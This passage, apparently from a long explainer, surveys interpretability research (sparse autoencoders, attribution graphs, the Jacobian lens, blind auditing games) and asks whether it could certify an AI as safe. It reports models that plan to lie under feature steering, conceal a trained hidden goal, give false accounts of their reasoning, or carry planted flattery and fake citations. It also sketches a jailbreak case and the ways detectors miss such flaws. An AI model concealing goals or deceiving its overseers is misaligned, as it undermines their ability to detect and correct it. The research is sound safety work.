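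In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the error in rebuilding the activations. This prevents the shrinkage, but a feature that ranks just below the k strongest is still set to zero.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the features are the ones the network uses. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, if the first two features always occur together at strength 1, the true description uses both and costs 2λ. But their directions add up to a vector of length 1 halfway between them, so a dictionary could rebuild the same activations with one merged feature at a cost of λ. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is only a stand-in for what they want, and that nobody has the true list of features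 to compare with.

The autoencoder doesn't name the directions it finds. To name a feature, a person or another AI reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. Anthropic's team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, check some of the labels by rating how well about 1,000 passages per feature matched, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Passages that activated a feature strongly nearly always matched its label, but those that activated it weakly matched less often. For example, a feature for trains, bridges and tunnels also responded weakly to instructions about which holes to use for particular machine parts.

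A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An existing scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature responds to the word "stop", although "stop" usually appears in other phrases. They tried a stricter method that describes features by patterns of words. For one feature, 97% of the pattern's predictions of activity were correct, but the pattern matched only 56% of the real activity. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

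Researchers test a feature's label by changing how strongly the feature is active and watching what the model does. Templeton's team found a feature that responded to mistakes in computer code in three programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When they forced it to three times its normal maximum, the model reported an error in a program that had none. When they gave the model a faulty program and forced the feature far below zero, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. This is good evidence that the feature helps the model deal with errors, but pushing a feature well past its normal range doesn't show how much the model relies on it in ordinary use.

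### From one layer to Claude and GPT-4

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many readable features from a one-layer language model. They split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, pursued the same approach in parallel. A one-layer model captures only shallow knowledge of the world, so the obvious worry was that the method would fail on models people actually used.

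In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders could work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

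They also found features for flattery, for flaws in computer security, for biological weapons, and for hiding one's strength until the right moment. Forcing a secrecy feature to five times its maximum led the model to plan, in its private notes, to lie to the user. In another experiment, they asked the model to forget a word. It claimed that it had, although a network of this kind can't forget a word on request. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When they strengthened that feature, or one for honesty, the model admitted that it had not forgotten the word.

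This is the closest the study came to catching a lie, and the autoencoder had not been trained to detect inner conflict. But the researchers already knew the answer was false. They wrote that many features might plausibly be useful for safety, but that their results did not show that any actually were.

The following month, Gao and colleagues reported a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4, trained on activations from 40 billion tokens of text at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. OpenAI's changes to the training reduced the share to 7%. Larger dictionaries did better on most of OpenAI's measures, but larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

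### What the dictionaries leave out

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, a measure of how much the activations differ from one piece of text to the next. The unexplained share, at most 35%, is not the share of concepts missing from the dictionaries, because a concept can strongly affect the model's behaviour while barely changing its activations.

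Gao and colleagues measured the gap's effect on the model by replacing GPT-4's activations at their chosen layer with the rebuilt ones and running the rest of the network as usual. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the layer's activations to zero. Zeroing them ruins the model so thoroughly that almost any dictionary looks good by comparison. The 10% figure shows that the part the dictionary leaves out contains things the model uses. It doesn't mean that the dictionary missed 90% of GPT-4's computation, because the last small improvements in a model's predictions take a huge amount of training.

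Some of the remainder may contain no concepts. OpenAI's results fit best on the assumption that part of the error would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. An auditor can safely ignore noise, but she would need a way to tell it from concepts that nobody has extracted yet.

Anthropic's researchers could name some of the missing concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but only about 60% of them had a feature in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. From this, the researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of roughly a billion working features. Their largest had about 12 million. They thought they were probably orders of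 magnitude short of a full list, even for one layer. With existing methods, extracting every feature from every layer would take much more computing power than training the model took.

There is also no obvious point at which such a list would be complete. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. This may help explain Astral Codex Ten's report that teams mapping the same model produced different maps. In 2024 Robert Aizi tried the method on a small network that plays the board game Othello, where researchers had a good idea of what to look for. His dictionaries found only 9 of 180 features describing the state of the board.

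### Google DeepMind's test

By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders without knowing how well they worked. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method would eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, it should already do something useful that simpler tools could not. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Google's model Gemma 2.

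They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on 4,046 requests. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, wording designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless requests quoted harmful text but asked only for a task such as counting its words. They tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other collections, using jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The team expected a probe built from a few meaningful features to do better on these requests than one that could use any accidental pattern in the activations.

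The opposite happened. A plain probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used only the best single feature from the dictionary couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fit them and did well on new requests of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

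The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder. This probe could combine any number of features rather than just a few, but it still did significantly worse on the unfamiliar requests than a probe on the original activations. This suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

The dictionary did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless training requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But the team thought it could have found the problem without a dictionary, given more time. The team corrected the problem before the final comparison. The correction slightly favoured the plain probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting.

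Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified changing course. But other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used dictionaries to build probes, remove knowledge from models, or steer them. The few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether text was a search pattern written in code. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. It still considered them useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, but doubted that they would transform the field. This partly led to the wider turn towards simpler methods that Nanda announced that December.

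### Replies and repairs

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who has built tools from these dictionaries, thought the DeepMind team was wrong to blame the autoencoder for the results of probes built from a few features. He argued that even if an autoencoder had split the activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not do better on unfamiliar requests than a plain one, so the experiment mainly tested whether a good classifier needs only a few concepts. This is a fair objection to the results for probes built from one or 20 features, but it doesn't explain why a probe did worse on the rebuilt activations. Marks accepts that poor rebuilding should lower people's opinion of sparse autoencoders.

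Marks thinks dictionaries are most useful when nobody has the examples needed to train a probe. In one of his experiments, a classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies but had learned to rely on their gender. The researchers identified the gender features by reading their labels and removed them, without any training examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later got good results by just deleting gendered words, and Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought. But he maintains that the argument still applies to harder cases. It might be very difficult, for instance, to collect examples that distinguish an AI that reports what it believes from one that reports what its supervisors believe.

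One participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise for people willing to put serious effort into collecting data. That may be right for most purposes, but before a pivotal act nobody would have examples of a very capable AI that was really planning to betray its operators. They could stage some with weaker models, but a probe trained on those might learn to recognise the staging. Templeton and colleagues have some evidence that dictionaries do better than probes when examples are scarce. They built probes from the same few examples they had used to find features, but could not interpret what the probes responded to, and most of the probes failed to steer the model. They do not yet know whether this advantage matters in practice.

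The method itself has improved. One fault is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to certain cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. Training encourages this because the loss is lower when one feature is active instead of two. A feature for lying could then fail to respond to one particular kind of lie, which would be a serious fault in a safety check. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by training small dictionaries inside larger ones. The small dictionaries have to rebuild the activations by themselves, so they need general features that still respond to the specific cases. Smith and colleagues called this a fairly minor change that seemed to have made substantial progress on absorption and on wrongly merged features. They recommended that future research focus on fixing faults like these instead of lowering the loss.

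Marks also questions whether a complete list is necessary. Many researchers had seen dictionaries as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of the network. He agrees that they should be disappointed, but he never relied on that plan himself. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. A certificate that needs only better than even odds fits this view better than it fits Elhage's hope of listing everything, but it would still have to show that something is not happening.

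### Showing that a danger is absent or idle

A dictionary is a good way to show that a network has a concept. Researchers find a feature, read the passages where it is active, raise or lower its activation and watch the effect. But any AI that could carry out a pivotal act would have the concept of betrayal, because it couldn't understand rivals, politics or most novels without it. The feature that Anthropic labelled "treacherous turns" was active on text about companies that broke their promises after a takeover, prosecutors who went back on a deal, and websites that filled up with adverts once they were popular. Finding this feature is almost no evidence of what Claude intends. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things.

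The auditor therefore has to know both when the feature is active and what the model is using it for, because activity alone can mislead her. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude simple questions about itself, such as how it was feeling, one of the most active features represented AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They pointed out that a model might use such a feature to explain that it is harmless. An alarm triggered by this feature would go off in many innocent conversations.

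Misses, where a concept is present but its feature is inactive, undermine a certificate more than false alarms do, and researchers know much less about them. They mostly test labels by taking passages where a feature is active and checking whether the concept is present. To measure the miss rate, they would have to take passages where the concept is present and check whether the feature is active. Templeton's team found this harder to do rigorously, because it is difficult to collect an unbiased set of passages about an abstract concept. As a basic check, they tried the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature was the most active each time, but nobody has a comparable set of sentences in which an AI is secretly planning to kill its operators.

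Suppose a dictionary covers dangerous plans about as well as it covers London's boroughs, so that 60% of the dangerous plans an AI might have would activate a feature the auditor is watching. The auditor would then miss 40% of them, only slightly fewer than with a tool that detects barely more than half of a model's problems. Like that tool, the dictionary could support a certificate if half of all candidate AIs were safe to begin with, but not if only 5 in 100 were. This is a rough illustration, and the real miss rate could be far higher or lower, because coverage of boroughs may not predict coverage of plans.

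It may be higher for rare concepts, because dictionaries mostly have features for what is common in their training text, and a plan to misuse a particular pivotal act would never have appeared there. But a model can describe something rare by combining common features. Templeton's team gives the example of New York City, which a model could represent as a large city that is not a capital and is in New York State. A plan to betray the operators might likewise show up as familiar features for secrecy, waiting and weapons. The auditor would then need to recognise the combination, and an AI planning a legitimate pivotal act might well have the same features active.

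Anthropic also found some encouraging evidence that features work in unfamiliar situations. Its autoencoder was trained only on text, but many of its features also worked on pictures. For example, a feature for insecure code responded to photographs of people getting past security barriers. If features generally carry over like this, a treachery feature learned from fiction might also respond to real treachery. The researchers describe these observations as very preliminary.

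None of this helps with what the dictionary fails to capture. The network's later layers use the original activations, including the part the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct, so a plan represented in that part can affect what the AI does without activating any feature. The DeepMind result makes this a practical concern, because harmful intent is something an auditor would look for. A probe on the raw activations can detect what the autoencoder missed, but only if someone already has examples of what to look for.

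Operators could instead run the AI on the rebuilt activations and discard the remainder, so that nothing could be hidden in it at that layer. This resembles the earlier suggestion of building a new system from the part of a model that people understand. But discarding the remainder at a single layer made GPT-4 much worse at predicting text, and the errors would probably accumulate if operators did it at every layer. An AI weakened that much might no longer be able to carry out the act. Operators would still have to understand how the features in the rebuilt activations work together.

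### Readable features and alien minds

Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI's thoughts to be too alien to translate. Published examples of features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, are weak evidence against this because researchers choose examples that are easy to understand. Picking features at random is a fairer test. Anthropic's team compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to explain each one and then predict when it would be active. The features were significantly easier to explain on average, so readable features are not limited to a few chosen examples.

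That is weaker evidence about the AIs that worry MIRI. The autoencoders and the models both learned from human writing, so one would expect the method to extract common human concepts first. Any alien concepts would more likely be in the rare features, in the remainder, or in features whose plausible labels fit only their strongest activity. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were also far from able to devise a pivotal act. Their readable features are consistent with both Yudkowsky's view and Olah's guess that concepts become clearer up to about human level and stranger after that.

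Elhage and colleagues allowed that some features might not make sense to people. They gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. The Othello network is a much milder case. Researchers first looked for features recording whether each square held a black or a white piece, but the network had recorded whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. That was easy to understand once someone had thought of it, and because the researchers were studying a board game, they could check their guess against the board.

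## Tracing the circuits behind an answer

An auditor who finds an active feature for betrayal still has to learn what the model is using it for. That depends on what activated the feature and what the feature then affects. Researchers call this chain of causes a circuit. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model arrived at one token of one answer.

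### A stand-in made of features

Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP layers, which consist of neurons and process the information at each position separately. Both kinds of layer read from and add to a running list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in this process, so it can show which concepts are present there but not how the network computed them. A transcoder instead takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict its output, using a few readable features in place of the neurons. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. If xₖ is the residual stream that layer k reads, the strengths of that layer's features are

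aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

and the transcoder's prediction of the layer's output is

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

Here E and D are grids of numbers that the transcoder learns, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. As with an autoencoder, training balances the prediction's accuracy against the number of active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token, and its normalised error was 21.7%.

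Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in a small 18-layer research model with the transcoder's predictions. The altered network's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary text, and it wasn't measured on Claude.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore make two adjustments. They measure the difference between each prediction and the real layer's output and add it back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so each position draws on the others exactly as it did when the original model read that prompt. These adjustments guarantee that the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that it works in the same way.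 Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the two agree but may differ further away.

Holding attention fixed also makes one feature's influence on another simple to calculate. It is the first feature's strength multiplied by a connection weight that stays constant for that prompt. The influences on a feature add up. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "capital" feature has strength 3 and a connection weight of 0.4. They contribute 1 and 1.2, so "say Austin" receives 2.2 in total. The graph shows each contribution as an arrow.

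Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the features and arrows that contribute least to the final token. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows may remain. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training text.

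The graph showed two routes from Dallas to Austin. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital" because it makes the model more likely to name one. Texas and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin". The second route was a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

All of that describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested whether it also held for the original model by changing features there. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model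 answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt was still about Dallas.

The substitution is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced Sacramento. The team also chose its labels and groups before measuring the effects. Some of its other checks are weaker evidence, because the researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and within those layers some of the effects agree with the graph automatically. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's final output. They also pushed features well outside their normal range, so the experiments are better evidence that a route exists than of how much the model normally relies on it.

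In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for models whose parameters anyone can download. *ADAG* (2026), by other researchers, reports a very similar two-step reasoning circuit in one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also describes software that automatically traces, groups and labels features across a set of questions about capitals. Earlier researchers had labelled features by hand.

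### Plans, explanations and a hidden goal

Knowing how a model finds Austin doesn't help an auditor much, but the same method can sometimes show what a model plans to write. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began that line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

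These features affected the rest of the line as well as its ending. The "rabbit" features helped the model choose the word "like", which prepares for the comparison, and suppressing them led it to write a line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. So the model had formed a small plan before its output revealed it, and the researchers could read and change that plan. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, and the method can't distinguish these cases.

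The graphs can also show that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is false. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the total is near 92, another determines from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ends in 5, and combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead anyone. It learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations, through a separate process from the one by which it learned to calculate.

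In another test, the model's false explanation was closer to cheating. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that a person had got 4 by hand. The model can't work out that cosine unaided. The graph showed that it divided 4 by 5 and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the model's written reasoning consistently ended at those instead. Someone who read only that reasoning would have seen an ordinary calculation. The researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find, and they could not explain why the model relied on the hint.

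The example closest to MIRI's concern is a model that other researchers had given a hidden goal. During training, a second network, called a reward model, often scores a language model's answers, and its preferences can be irrational. The researchers had trained a version of Claude on fictional documents about such preferences, then trained it to satisfy some of them without admitting it. The model also began to satisfy preferences it had only read about, such as one for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself.

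Lindsey and colleagues built a transcoder with 10 million features for this model, one of which represented the reward model's preferences. They gave the model 100 short questions or statements formatted as conversations with an AI assistant, and the feature was active in all of them. Without that format, the same words activated it in only one case, a request for a poem. The goal had apparently become part of how the model played the assistant, whatever the subject.

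Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of an extra verse after a poem from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, it cut the share of completions that recommended calling the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and the share that urged the user to vote from 56% to 0%. The fictional reward model rewarded both behaviours. But when the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, ordinary cooking features contributed most to the recommendation. Training had apparently created a separate habit of mentioning chocolate, so an auditor who removed the goal might leave some of the trained behaviour in place.

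MIRI doubted anyone would make this sort of finding, which connects an internal pattern to a concealed aim and to the model's behavior. But the researchers knew the goal before they started, unlike a team in a blind audit. Their transcoder was also trained on the fictional documents, so it had plenty of examples from which to form a feature for that goal. The operators of an AI built for a pivotal act would not have a document describing its secret aims.

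### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained person can often spot a key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, but experiments take more time. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, while current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

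The most serious omission is attention, because a graph can show what information moved between two positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it left out the important step, which was how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The graphs hold attention fixed, which could mislead an auditor. For example, a user can trick Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling the word "bomb" from the initials of an innocent phrase and then ask how to make one. The model begins to comply but refuses when it starts its next sentence. Lindsey and colleagues turned off features associated with starting a new sentence. The model still refused when they held attention fixed, but it kept helping when they let attention respond to the change. An auditor who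 relied on the first experiment would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

Attention patterns depend on pairs of features, one at the position receiving information and one at the position supplying it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest tracing these pairs, but with 235 active features at each position, just two positions could have as many as about 55,000 pairs. They call the right treatment of attention one of the most important problems for future work.

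The graphs also show only active features, but a model may do something dangerous because a safeguard failed to activate. In the same refusal case, the graph couldn't explain why the model hadn't refused as soon as it wrote "bomb". The researchers guessed that it had not yet connected the word with the request to make one. When they forced a "make a bomb" feature to activate on that word, the model could refuse at once. But they had to think of that explanation themselves before testing it, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

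Error nodes sometimes make up almost all of part of a graph, as they did where a user had disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and letters. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace how it had recognised the request. A transcoder is likely to do badly on text unlike its training data, and an AI carrying out an unprecedented act would presumably receive a lot of such text.

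Even the features that a graph shows may work differently in the original model than in the stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. People also mislabel features. From text examples alone, the researchers thought one feature meant that a sum ended in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this by testing every two-digit sum, and they point out that separating dozens of shades of refusal must be much harder.

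Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against exaggerating how ready the method is for safety audits, and call the gaps in understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that a powerful AI is safe. They say that finding nothing would probably justify only a very modest change of mind. Suppose a graph would expose a dangerous plan a quarter of the time. If 5 in every 100 candidate AIs are safe, a clean graph raises a candidate's chance of being safe from 5% to about 6.6%. If half are safe, the chance rises from 50% to 57%. Eleven clean graphs would raise a 5% chance above 50% if each graph was an independent chance to catch the plan. But if the plan depended on attention or on concepts that the transcoder lacked, all eleven could miss it for the same reason.

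### Reading words a model has not said

A quicker approach is to ask which words a model's activations make it likely to say, without tracing how it produced them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with the Jacobian lens. If hₖ is the residual stream at layer k, a small change in hₖ will change the residual stream at the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. The table that records how much each number at the end changes for a small change in each number at layer k is called a Jacobian. The researchers average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one grid, Jₖ, for each layer. The lens then skips all the remaining layers:

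word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jₖhₖ))

Here W is the grid that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens averages over contexts because it is meant to pick out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, and an activation may lead to a particular word in one context for reasons specific to it.

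When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did so, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other tests, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code, worked out a protein's function from its sequence, and recognised that some search results contained an attempt to hijack it.

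The traces of trained-in flaws mentioned earlier were single words. The lens produced "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. As with dictionary features, the word alone doesn't reveal an intention, since the lens might well also produce "trick" in a model that detects an attempt to trick it.

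Gurnee and colleagues checked that these concepts affect behaviour by altering them. They could swap the strengths of two words' directions without changing the rest of the activation, as in the earlier example of France and China. In another experiment described earlier, they removed the model's awareness of being tested, which had appeared as words such as "fake" and "fictional". Such changes are better evidence than the word lists, because replacing a word that merely accompanied the model's reasoning would not change its answers. The main results also held when the researchers varied how they built the lens, for example by freezing attention or averaging over a different number of prompts.

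The study had some outside scrutiny before it appeared. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026. Anthropic was still revising its report at the time, partly in response to their questions.

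In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. The workspace also carries only part of the model's processing, so the lens might miss a harmful response that has become automatic.

### One prompt and every prompt

Yudkowsky's complaint about layer 47 was that researchers would understand some of an AI's attention but not whether it was plotting. The graphs of 2025 leave attention unexplained, but they can sometimes show that a model has a plan, what the plan is, and that the plan shapes its words. The complaint therefore no longer holds as a claim about what interpretability could never do. It still counts against certifying an AI as safe, partly because the plans in these studies were small and partly because each finding is about a particular prompt.

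A certificate has to support something like "on every input the AI is likely to meet during the act, it will not choose to cause a catastrophe". A graph supports a claim about a single prompt, such as "the model chose this word because of these features", which can be completely correct without supporting the certificate. The graph's attention patterns and error nodes come from that prompt, and it leaves out whatever was inactive on it. Hubinger's deceptive AI, which reconsiders only when something very weird happens, might give researchers nothing to trace on ordinary prompts. The model with the hidden goal was much easier to catch because its goal was active in every conversation the researchers tried.

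Tracing more prompts would provide evidence only about prompts of the same kind. Suppose researchers traced 1,000 ordinary prompts at an hour and a half each, about nine months of full-time work for one person. If they found no dangerous plan, and the method never missed one, they could be 95% confident that such a plan was active on fewer than about 0.3% of ordinary prompts. That result wouldn't carry over to the pivotal act, which isn't an ordinary prompt, and a dangerous plan active on that one occasion would be enough to cause disaster.

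Automation could reduce the labour. To help label the features in a graph, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write four or five variations on a prompt, changing the people or places but keeping the structure. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Software like this can show whether a circuit found with a prompt about Dallas also works for Oakland, but not what the AI will do in a situation that no one has thought to describe.

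Researchers could instead write a prompt that describes the pivotal act and trace how the AI responds. They could also suppress its recognition that the situation was staged, as Gurnee and colleagues did. This is probably the best test these methods offer, but its reliability would still depend on how closely the prompt resembled the real situation. Soares's objection to checking plans also applies, because if the act involves experiments whose results nobody knows yet, researchers can't include those results in the prompt.

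Ameisen and colleagues also looked for a description that doesn't depend on the prompt. The fixed connections between a transcoder's features, called virtual weights, could in principle form a wiring diagram that applies to every input. But with millions of features sharing one residual stream, almost every feature is connected to every other. Many strong connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect. The researchers filter these out by measuring how often two features are active together in a large sample of text. This makes the diagram much easier to read, but it could be the wrong filter for certifying an AI for a pivotal act. An unprecedented situation might activate two features together for the first time, and a connection the researchers had filtered out would then have an effect.

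The wiring diagram worked best for addition, where the researchers could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even then, the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was unexpectedly active when Claude predicted when an astronomical measurement would end, and when it supplied the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. In the second case, Claude was apparently adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. The tests covered every two-digit sum, but the researchers would probably not have thought to include journal citations.

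Operators might not need a statement about every input if they could read the AI's thoughts during the act and stop it when they saw a dangerous plan. Attribution graphs are far too slow for this, since each explains one token and takes hours to understand. The Jacobian lens would be much faster, because a reading takes only a few simple calculations per layer. The certificate would then rest on the claims that the lens would reveal a dangerous plan before the AI did anything irreversible, and that stopping halfway would be safe. The first claim still covers inputs that nobody has tried, but it concerns one instrument and one kind of thought, so it may be easier to support than a claim about everything the AI might do.

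## Blind tests on models with known flaws

Nobody can measure how often a tool such as the Jacobian lens would miss a dangerous plan in an ordinary model. If the tool finds nothing wrong with Claude, either Claude is sound or the tool missed something, and researchers have no independent way to tell which. So they plant a flaw by training a model to have a hidden habit or goal and to deny it, then give the model to auditors who haven't been told about it. The share of flawed models that get past the auditors is the miss rate. If the auditors also receive some sound models, the share of those they wrongly flag is the false-alarm rate.

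### The miss rate a certificate needs

Suppose that 90% of the systems a laboratory might build are misaligned, and that its detector misses 5% of misaligned systems and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 900 are misaligned, and the detector passes 45 of those. It also passes 95 of the 100 aligned ones. So 45 of the 140 systems that pass are misaligned, or 32%. A system that passes would meet MIRI's fifty percent bar if misalignment were the only risk, but an aligned system could still make a mistake in carrying out the act.

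If the laboratory drew fresh, independent candidates until one passed, it would test about seven on average, and the chance that the passing candidate was misaligned would still be 32%. Training candidates against the detector, the subject of MIRI's fifth claim, could raise that chance. If training raised the miss rate to 50%, the detector would pass 450 misaligned systems along with the same 95 sound ones, so 83% of the systems that passed would be misaligned.

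Misses matter much more than false alarms here. If the false alarm rate is 5%, a miss rate above about 10.6% makes a system that passes more likely than not to be misaligned. If the miss rate is 5%, the detector could wrongly reject half of all sound systems, and a system that passed would still have only a 47% chance of being misaligned. The laboratory would waste a lot of money on the sound systems it rejected, but it could still certify one that passed.

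Measuring such a low miss rate takes many flawed models. If a detector caught all of 27 flawed models, an auditor could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below 10.6%. To be equally confident that the rate was below 5%, the auditor would need the detector to catch all of 59. Both bounds hold only if the planted flaws are a fair sample of the flaws that real candidates might have.

### Auditing games

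Sam Marks and colleagues ran a well-known blind test in 2025, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They used a model whose hidden goal was to score well with a fictional reward model, the same goal that Lindsey and colleagues traced with attribution graphs. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

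Three of the four teams succeeded, which is good evidence that skilled people can find this particular hidden goal. Because all four studied the same model, the 25% miss rate is weak evidence of how often they would miss others. The game also included no sound models, so it didn't measure how often teams would wrongly judge one to be flawed.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI investigator that starts afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, others invent citations about AI safety, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with fictional documents describing it, and used two methods to train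 the models not to confess.

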